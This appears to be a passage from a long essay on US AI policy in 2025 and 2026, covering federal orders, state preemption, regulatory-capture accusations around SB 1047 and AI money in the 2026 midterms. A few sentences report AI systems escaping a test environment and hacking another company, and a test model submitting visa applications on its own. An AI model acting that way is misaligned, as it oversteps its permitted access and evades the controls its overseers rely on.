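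Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which said that AI must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The White House gave another reason in the accompanying fact sheet, accusing Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The complaint about control best fits the reporting duties in Biden's order, and the complaint about social agendas fits its passages on equity.

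The replacement order cut both agendas by directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance. Civil rights statutes stayed in force, but the EEOC and the Labor Department have both withdrawn guidance on AI-driven discrimination, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a critical reading of a later order. In April 2025 Trump also told agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority.

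### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the policy its best-known statement on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He began by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead (The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025) and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025).

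Vance also addressed bias, but he meant bias in the opinions a chatbot expresses, not discrimination in decisions such as whom a bank turns down. AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* reports that he promised American AI would be free from ideological bias and that the country would never restrict its citizens' free speech.

Vance's speech did not itself change any rules. It also included a caveat, quoted in the approving opinion piece *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". In the lines these outlets quote, he contrasts safety with opportunity, whereas the distraction argument contrasts it with present harms. His position is therefore ordinary opposition to regulation, closer to Andreessen's manifesto than to Midha's interview.

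### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute, a small federal body that tested advanced models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

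The tasks listed below that quotation are less dramatic. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate their models, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". SB 1047 addressed largely the same dangers. Nine months earlier, the R Street coalition had told Governor Newsom that these dangers were "entirely theoretical".

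The centre's change of name weakened frontier policy less than Lutnick's rhetoric implied. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed it on behalf of an advocacy group as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission". Lutnick did turn the centre towards industry's needs and also told it to resist "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology, but none of its listed tasks concerns discrimination.

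### The Action Plan and "woke AI"

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the strategy Trump had ordered in January. His foreword called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes the main argument against regulation, that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan would steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, though it accepted their right to pass "prudent" ones. It kept some frontier work, calling for federal evaluation of the most capable models for national security risks and for research on how to control AI systems.

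The plan treated social harms differently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes a voluntary framework that organisations use to find and manage the risks of their AI. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) quotes the plan's call to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In 2024 Lofgren had accused SB 1047 of neglecting misinformation, discrimination and environmental effects, and she and her colleagues had pointed to federal work on AI risk as the better approach. Less than a year later, the administration was removing much of the language about those harms from the main federal guide.

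The effect on practice is harder to judge. NIST could delete every mention of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and still advise companies to check whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another. But a company would now find it easier to justify skipping that check.

According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the plan also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, to review its past orders and court settlements. The agency was to seek to change or drop any that would stifle AI innovation.

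An executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" accompanied the plan. The order allows agencies to buy only "unbiased" AI that shows "ideological neutrality", but Tech Policy Press found little detail in it on how to measure this. A senior official told reporters that DEI was the "main" target, according to the news site FedScoop. The stated aim, in the plan's words, was AI that reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

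This order did not change frontier policy. It replaced one policy on bias with another, which addressed a model's political slant rather than its effects on applicants or tenants. It also used government purchasing to regulate models, which was in tension with the administration's wish for the state to leave developers alone.

### State laws

After the federal government retreated, states became the main source of both frontier rules and harm-focused rules, so Republicans turned to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Their 2025 budget bill, nicknamed the "Big Beautiful Bill", at one stage included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked rules on chatbots and hiring software as well as frontier models. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote shows that few senators would defend the moratorium, but not which of the threatened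 laws they valued.

By November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress by issuing an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It gives three reasons: fifty different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some states regulate beyond their borders; and some force companies to "embed ideological bias within models".

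The only state law it names is Colorado's AI Act, which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results". This concern has some basis. If a lender's model predicts defaults accurately and members of one group default more often, making approvals equal across groups would mean overriding accurate predictions. But the Colorado act relied on existing discrimination law, which generally lets a business keep a criterion that it can justify. The software is also often wrong, and correcting its errors makes its output more truthful. CBCF cites NIST's finding that many facial recognition algorithms falsely matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones.

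An executive order cannot repeal state law, so Trump used the tools he had:

- **Lawsuits.** The Attorney General would set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- **Money.** States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband funds, and perhaps to other grants.
- **Federal agencies.** The Federal Communications Commission would consider a disclosure standard that overrides state ones. The FTC would explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
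- **Legislation.** Advisers would draft a proposal for Congress to preempt state laws that conflicted with the order.

The order threatened both AI safety and AI bias policy. A federal disclosure standard could displace the reports that California's SB 53 requires from frontier developers. The order also gave the FTC a task aimed at bias laws like Colorado's.

| Date | Event | Frontier policy | Bias policy |
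|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump replaces Biden's order | Cut: reporting duties end | Cut: equity goals go, and agencies later withdraw guidance |
| February 2025 | Vance's speech | Attacked, with no change in rules | Redefined as ideological bias |
| June 2025 | Lutnick renames the AI Safety Institute | Narrowed to security; testing stays voluntary | Not among the new tasks |
| July 2025 | Senate rejects the moratorium | State rules survive | State rules survive |
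| July 2025 | Action Plan | Burdensome rules discouraged, security evaluations kept | Cut: federal framework to lose its references to DEI |
| July 2025 | "Woke AI" order | Unaffected | Replaced by a test of neutrality for federal purchases |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | State disclosure rules threatened | Colorado's act named as a target |

### The administration's case

Washington's main argument was competition with China. The December order describes American companies as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and whoever leads in AI may gain a lasting military and economic advantage. A rule that slows American laboratories doesn't slow Chinese ones, so a country that regulates for safety on its own could end up less safe. This is a serious argument against heavy frontier rules that even people worried about catastrophe can accept.

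The AI race argument supports less than the administration used it to justify. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out that the United States had little regulation to remove compared with Europe, and even with some of China's own rules. The race also doesn't explain why NIST should delete words from a voluntary document, or why a landlord in Denver should not have to tell a tenant that software rejected them, since neither has much to do with how fast anyone trains a model.

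The administration justified those decisions on grounds of free speech and equal treatment. Under a rule against misinformation, somebody has to decide what is false, and conservatives feared that officials and technology companies would use that power against them. That fear is reasonable to a point, but a government that refuses to buy models whose slant it dislikes exercises a similar power. To meet its requirements, companies may well change a model for all their customers rather than maintain a separate version for Washington.

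The argument about equal treatment rests on a different idea of discrimination. The administration thinks the law should forbid treating people differently because of race or sex but should not require equal results. On this view, a duty to avoid unequal results is pressure to discriminate, as the Justice Department argued against Colorado. Someone who believes this thinks Colorado's act would have created victims, so they do not see repealing it as abandoning victims of a present harm. Americans had argued about this for decades before anyone used software to rank job applicants, and evidence about AI will not settle it.

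Still, the administration's own principle of equal treatment gives a reason to test such software. A model can treat people differently by race without anyone intending it, for instance by relying on a postcode that stands in for race. A rejected applicant cannot see this, however the courts define discrimination. The administration could have dropped disparate impact and kept a duty to check for hidden differences in treatment, but none of the 2025 orders and plans proposed such a duty.

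### The harms it did act on

The administration did support some harm-focused rules. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them, with enforcement by the FTC. Opponents of SB 1047 had said they wanted this kind of law.

The December order also gave state child-safety laws some protection from preemption. It called for a national framework under which "children are protected" and told the President's advisers not to propose preempting those laws. This exemption limits what the advisers may propose to Congress, but the sections on lawsuits and broadband money don't repeat it.

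Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity also addresses crime. It tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computer systems, and it offers better defences to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. CBCF, a critic of the administration, concedes that this may be beneficial, since attacks on hospitals hurt patients.

Deepfake abuse, dangers to children and hacking mostly have a culprit whom nearly everyone condemns. Andreessen, Casado and Midha had limited "real harm" to much the same kinds of cases. That excludes biased hiring or lending software, because the company using it is usually an ordinary business doing something legal, and whether it has wronged anyone is disputed.

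### Frontier policy returns

Federal interest in dangerous models grew again in 2026. The June order set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Whether a model qualifies depends on a classified test of its hacking abilities. The order rules out any compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as building human values into a system, to AI security, such as defence against cyberattacks. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, a much more forceful step than anything in the order.

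Congress moved in the same direction while still trying to override the states. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the draft as writing existing federal programmes into law. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

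By September, Senate negotiators wanted stricter rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop the release of unsafe models. It too would override state AI laws. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development than before, though McDaniel did not expect quick results.

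In September, AI executives signed an accord with Trump that he called "morally binding". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It first met officially on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

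Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to the White House, they discussed no new laws or rules.

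Bias policy had no comparable revival. The FTC chairman, who helps lead the task force on frontier models, had been ordered in December to explain when federal law overrides state rules on models' outputs.

CBCF found no mention of civil rights or algorithmic discrimination in the June order. Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced her Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act in December 2025. It would ban AI that causes a disparate impact in important areas of life and require testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service still listed it as proposed legislation in July 2026.

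Washington had also failed to stop the states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the December order, states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that order and insists that no president or agency can erase a state law. EPIC's claim is stronger for presidents than for agencies, which can sometimes override state law where Congress has given them the power.

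### Did the retreat on safety help bias policy?

In 2025 the federal administration stopped treating catastrophe as a reason to regulate AI, but it did not turn to regulating hiring software instead. This counts against anyone who told lawmakers that dropping frontier rules would by itself bring action on real harms.

The events of 2025 are weaker evidence against the ethics researchers, who claimed that attention is limited, not that every government would use it well. An administration that regards bias rules as harmful will not write them, however much time it has. The researchers could also argue that officials who want such rules would have made more progress if there had been less talk of extinction. The events of 2025 cannot test that argument, because the people in charge did not want the rules.

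An attack on frontier policy can damage bias policy even when nobody intends it, because both depend on much the same resources: federal experts who can test a model, companies that must disclose what they know, and a standards agency that writes down good practice. Biden had put both agendas in one order, so both were removed when Trump revoked it. But Trump's officials also had separate reasons to attack each agenda, so it is impossible to say how much of the damage to bias policy came from this shared dependence.

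Newsom tightened both kinds of rule in California in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that the preferences of those in power matter more than how they divide their attention. Congress may soon offer a better comparison. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, says this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If many members want frontier rules and many want Clarke's bill, Congress would have to choose how much time to give each, though Trump could still veto whatever it passed.

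## Who gains from catastrophe talk, and who gains from dismissing it?

Some AI companies could profit from fear of catastrophe, while others, and their investors, could profit from dismissing it. Each side has attributed the other's views to profit. Critics of the leading laboratories accuse them of promoting fear to win rules that shut out rivals. Critics of investors and open-model companies accuse them of playing down the danger to avoid costs and liability. Both accusations imply predictions about who should have supported SB 1047, and both sets of predictions are wrong in some important cases.

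### Baptists and bootleggers

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, set out the theory behind the accusation against the laboratories. In 1976 he had joined a government council that reviewed costly regulations, and he was surprised to find that some companies were afraid he would remove the rules. He concluded that a rule can protect a company from competition. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they close the legal sellers.

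Yandle's theory is testable because it predicts that the bootleggers will support a law that hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. The theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory of regulation to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He describes the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but in his account the big banks took over the reform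 and are now much larger.

Andreessen then extended the term "bootleggers" to anyone paid a salary or grant to "foster AI panic", including AI ethicists. Being paid gives someone an interest in the debate, but that is different from gaining by shutting out competitors, and by his standard a venture capital firm's policy staff would be bootleggers too. He conceded that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and went on to discuss the arguments themselves.

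On 29 October 2023, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to benefit the firms it governs. In the same post, reproduced by DailyAI, he said Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. His account cast the executives as bootleggers, who support regulation for profit, and the two scientists as Baptists, who support it on principle. Hassabis denied the charge, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta gave its models away and would have lost out if open AI were restricted.

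### Sacks and the cost of compliance

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, has been the most persistent accuser. That October he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). According to The Decoder, the criticism centred on the company's support for SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

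In March 2026 Sacks softened his charge of regulatory capture. According to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026), he still objected that Anthropic wanted companies to ask Washington's permission to release models or sell chips, but he allowed that its motive might be ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors. That motive would make Anthropic a Baptist rather than a bootlegger. By August he was calling its strategy regulatory capture again, and he repeated the charge when Amodei published a plan for federal legislation on 30 November.

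This time he gave a reason. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, but companies that build many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). His economic argument is sound. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year would take about 0.03 percent of the $65 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic had reportedly reached by August, but 40 percent of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $50 million.

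But the argument fails where a law exempts most start-ups, as SB 53's revenue threshold does and SB 1047's cost threshold would have done. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei made this point in August, saying that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks has a better case against rules that cover all AI companies, such as the baseline standards that Newsom's administration recommended in November. Small models can be dangerous too, so a legislature may have to choose between covering them and protecting small firms.

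People who fear regulatory capture need not reach Sacks's conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who distrusts the labs can ask for stricter rules than the labs propose, or for other people to write them.

### The accusation against investors and open-model companies

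The journalist Garrison Lovely made the opposite accusation during the campaign over SB 1047. In *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024), he described the bill's opponents as "AI's capitalists" defending "their perceived material interests" against workers, civil society and the public. Those interests include avoiding the expense of audits and safety tests, and avoiding liability, which can cost much more, especially for a developer that cannot recall an openly released model.

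Lovely also pointed out that a16z, which claimed to speak for "little tech", had invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and that Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. These ties embarrass the firm, but they also make its motives harder to judge. If SB 1047 had created a cartel of large laboratories, the firm's stake in OpenAI would have gained value while its start-ups lost some. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect would have been larger.

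Yandle's theory can also describe opposition to regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another former government economist, applies it to a period of deregulation and finds that the kind of moral argument that wins depends on who is in office. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers want the same law, which limits how well the theory fits the campaign against SB 1047. AI ethics researchers could be seen as the Baptists, and the investors who borrowed their complaint about distraction as the bootleggers who profit from it, but the researchers wanted stricter rules on AI companies and the investors did not.

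### Testing both accusations on SB 1047

If the leading laboratories wanted to shut out rivals, they would probably have supported SB 1047, while newcomers and open-model companies would have opposed it. If companies wanted to avoid costs, everyone who might have to comply would probably have opposed it, along with their investors.

| Company or person | Position on SB 1047 | Prediction if laboratories want to shut out rivals | Prediction if companies want to avoid costs |
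|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Support | Oppose |
| Google | Opposed | Support | Oppose |
| Anthropic | Qualified support, after amendments | Support | Oppose |
| Meta | Opposed | Oppose | Oppose |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Supported | Oppose | Oppose |
| a16z | Opposed | Unclear | Oppose |

The accusation of regulatory capture is wrong about OpenAI, Google and Musk. Altman and Hassabis, two of the three executives LeCun had accused, worked for companies that opposed SB 1047, the most important frontier AI bill in the country. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side, concluded that this proved the accusers "exactly wrong". The companies' opposition does refute the claim that the bill was a plot by the biggest laboratories.

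Opposing SB 1047 doesn't show that AI companies would oppose every frontier rule. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security matter and belonged with the federal government, and a Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. A lab could fight a state liability law while hoping for a federal licensing scheme that it could help design. Lovely replied that Republicans had already promised to block meaningful federal legislation, so asking for a national law in 2024 was close to asking for no law. But if both support for SB 1047 and opposition to it count as evidence of capture, the accusation can't be tested.

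Anthropic fits the capture accusation better than any other company, but the changes it requested don't support the accusation. It wanted to replace what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement" with a rule that let developers write their own safety plans and made them share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. That would have made the law easier for all its competitors too, and a bootlegger wants the opposite. The request looks more like an attempt to limit Anthropic's own costs, and it disappointed safety groups that had expected the company to welcome oversight. But cost avoidance can't explain why Anthropic then supported a bill that still imposed audits and shutdown requirements on it.

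Cost is a better predictor of who opposed SB 1047, with Anthropic and Musk the only exceptions. But companies oppose most rules that would cost them money, so their opposition is easy to predict, and the accusation is that they *dismiss the risk* because of the cost. OpenAI opposed the bill while agreeing that the risks were serious. LeCun did dismiss them, but he held the same views before the bill and kept them after he left Meta. The opposition to SB 1047 shows that companies resist costs, but not that the costs determine what their scientists believe.

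### Musk's two positions

Musk endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August 2024, in the last week of the legislative session. He said it was "a tough call" that would upset some people, and compared AI to any other product that poses a potential risk to the public. Hetzner (2024) points out in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that the law would probably have affected Musk, because xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis.

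SB 1047's duties would have applied to xAI's largest models as much as to OpenAI's, and xAI was the younger company with less revenue to pay for them. The bill is therefore a poor example of regulation helping a newcomer by slowing the leaders, a benefit critics had suggested Musk stood to gain when he signed the pause letter.

Musk supported a frontier rule, but in April 2026 his company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which is harm-focused. This is the reverse of borrowing the "real harms" argument to oppose frontier rules. Avoiding costs explains the lawsuit but not his support for the frontier rule, and the accusation of regulatory capture explains neither.

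Musk's case doesn't show that concern about catastrophe crowded out concern about discrimination, although AI ethics researchers could cite him as someone who worries about catastrophe while his company fights a law on discrimination. A company that had never thought about catastrophe could just as reasonably raise xAI's constitutional objections. The lawsuit is also better evidence of what xAI was prepared to fight for than an endorsement on social media, because suing a state means paying lawyers and posting an endorsement costs almost nothing.

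### When the laboratories asked for limits

By late 2026 the laboratories were calling for the kind of restrictions that critics alleging regulatory capture had wrongly expected them to support in 2024. On 12 September the four biggest endorsed a slower pace of development, even if it meant less growth (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 30 November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. The same day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

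The companies' change of position could be explained by commercial interest or by fear of the technology. We can't tell which from the timing, because the reasons for both had grown. Anthropic's revenue had increased more than sevenfold in under a year, and in July OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

The content of the proposals is somewhat more informative. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. This would most disadvantage whichever company has the best model, and competitors could use the time to catch up. It is less clear who would gain from a ceiling on intelligence, because it could protect the companies that reach it first from others that might have overtaken them.

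Critics also accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that in June the company suggested a slowdown might benefit the world, days after filing confidentially to go public. Two months later the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and were making it harder to build data centres. The warnings could attract customers to Anthropic while harming the industry, but they would then harm Anthropic too, because it also needs data centres.

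### The money in the 2026 midterms

People who disagreed about frontier rules also spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wanted one national framework to override state AI laws, and aimed to defeat lawmakers who pushed for tougher rules (Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists who paid for it and for the groups on the other side:

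| Group | Main sources of money | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Amodei and Anthropic researchers; Anthropic also gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
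| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Gage used federal filings up to 6 November to count $27.9 million in spending by Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million by its opponents. Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 seats. Federal filings omit spending on state races, such as Meta's.

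Not all of the $44.4 million came from AI laboratories or from people who fear catastrophe. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together campaign mainly against the industry's political power. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, while Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's own gift on elections. That restriction matters less than it appears to, because Public First can use Anthropic's money for policy work and ask other donors to pay for campaigns.

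The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's frontier AI law. Bores lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation", so Leading the Future defeated Bores without getting a nominee who opposes regulation. In November, Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, to Congress.

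The general election is poor evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and nearly all the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. Public First's results also suggest that party mattered more than AI money, since it backed candidates from both parties and its winners were mostly Democrats. In Florida's 25th district it backed the losing Republican, while Leading the Future backed the winning Democrat. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

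Spending totals also don't show what voters heard. Groups that want to block AI laws and groups that fear catastrophe can both help a candidate with advertisements about taxes or immigration. Unless the advertisements discussed AI harms, election results can't show which harms worry voters. Even a donor's choice of candidate can mislead. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the network spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

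Hashim and Irwin also report that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI staff, some of whom had given money to groups on the other side. Brockman and the staff depend on the same company, so its commercial interest can't explain their disagreement. Two months later he joined Altman in asking for limits on superintelligence. He could support both Leading the Future and those limits if he thinks the federal government should set strict limits and the states should set none, but neither accusation would have led us to expect that.

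### Why interest can't settle the question

Self-interest explains the details of what companies asked for better than it explains which side they took. It explains a16z's emphasis on start-ups, Meta's emphasis on open source and Anthropic's request for lighter enforcement. It also helps explain how a disagreement about probabilities attracted tens of millions of dollars. It doesn't explain Musk's position in 2024 or the split inside OpenAI, for which people's beliefs about the risk are a more natural explanation.

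Knowing who profits from a claim about AI risk doesn't show whether the claim is true. Whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen depends on the model, the person and the available defences, not on who owns shares in Anthropic or which start-ups a16z has backed. The accusations of self-interest could both be true, since Anthropic might profit from saying that the danger is serious and a16z from saying that it is science fiction. Rejecting both claims for that reason would teach us nothing about the danger. A motive may be a reason to check a claim more carefully, but the check has to use evidence about what AI systems can do.

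## How did AI ethics researchers respond to the borrowing?

Some researchers who made the distraction argument prominent now reject both accelerationists and people who fear catastrophe, viewing both as fooled by the same hype. Others stress the power of AI companies more than the dangers of any particular system. Unions, women's groups and consumer groups with similar concerns often went further and supported rules for frontier AI. In 2025 DAIR, which had published the March 2023 statement, joined many of these groups and several AI safety organisations in opposing federal preemption.

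### Boosters and doomers

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna turned their case into a book, *The AI Con*, in the spring of 2025. The publisher's summary presents both the fear of an AI takeover and the expectation that AI will replace doctors and teachers as symptoms of corporate hype. According to Voices of VR, a technology podcast, the book groups "boosters", who promise abundance, with "doomers", who predict catastrophe, because both assume that AI is all-powerful and inevitable. *Forget the AI boosters and doomers* (Wink, 2026) describes Bender and Hanna's alternative as a focus on the threats that are already here.

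An investor who attacks doomers while promising that AI will save the world has therefore kept half of this argument and is a target of the other half. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* similarly argues that when accelerationists insult cautious people as "decels", they give the false impression that their views are very different from those of longtermists, who think the far future should dominate today's decisions.

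Both camps believe that AI will become extremely powerful, but they disagree about what should be done about it, which is what a lawmaker needs to know. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, while a16z campaigned to defeat it. Prospect calls them "rival schools", which describes their politics better than grouping them together. The premise that AI is mostly hype has also become harder to defend since AI agents began breaking into companies' computers.

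In a June 2024 episode of their podcast, *Senate Dot Roadmap Dot Final Dot No Really Dot Docx*, Bender and Hanna (2024) applied their view to the plan for AI legislation that came out of Senator Chuck Schumer's forums, which they considered centred on industry. They objected that the process had produced no laws, and concluded that the senators could have spent the time "making useful laws". Martin Casado of a16z had complained to one of the forums about diverted attention, but had not proposed a law.

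These researchers have not softened towards people who fear catastrophe. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna criticised Senator Bernie Sanders in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark, calling this part of a "descent into doomerism". After the November elections, they complained in *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* that leading Democrats were deepening their ties to both the tech industry and "'AI safety' grifters".

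### An argument about corporate power

Meredith Whittaker had objected to the concentration of power from the start. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Belshaw admires an interview in which Whittaker traces AI to companies that gather personal data through surveillance and then claim that the resulting statistical systems are intelligent.

This version of the argument doesn't depend on how dangerous future AI will be. If the problem is that a few companies are unaccountable, a rule on frontier AI can be one way to hold them accountable. According to the California Senate, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, defended the bill on this ground, saying it was past time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power". Accountable Tech's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024) called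 the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies".

SB 1047 would also have set up a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which was relevant to people who worry about corporate power but not about catastrophe. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* explains that CalCompute would have offered an alternative to the handful of companies that rent out computing power. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) mentions the lost access to CalCompute in its subheading.

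Whittaker and Olle wanted the law to restrict the largest companies more tightly. Accelerationists such as Marc Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon had also used part of the power argument, but neither drew that conclusion.

By 2026 the power argument had funding, though not from ethics researchers. Gage classes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together as "AI Populists", who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. The AI ethics faction, by contrast, has influence but spends nothing on elections.

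### Who supported SB 1047?

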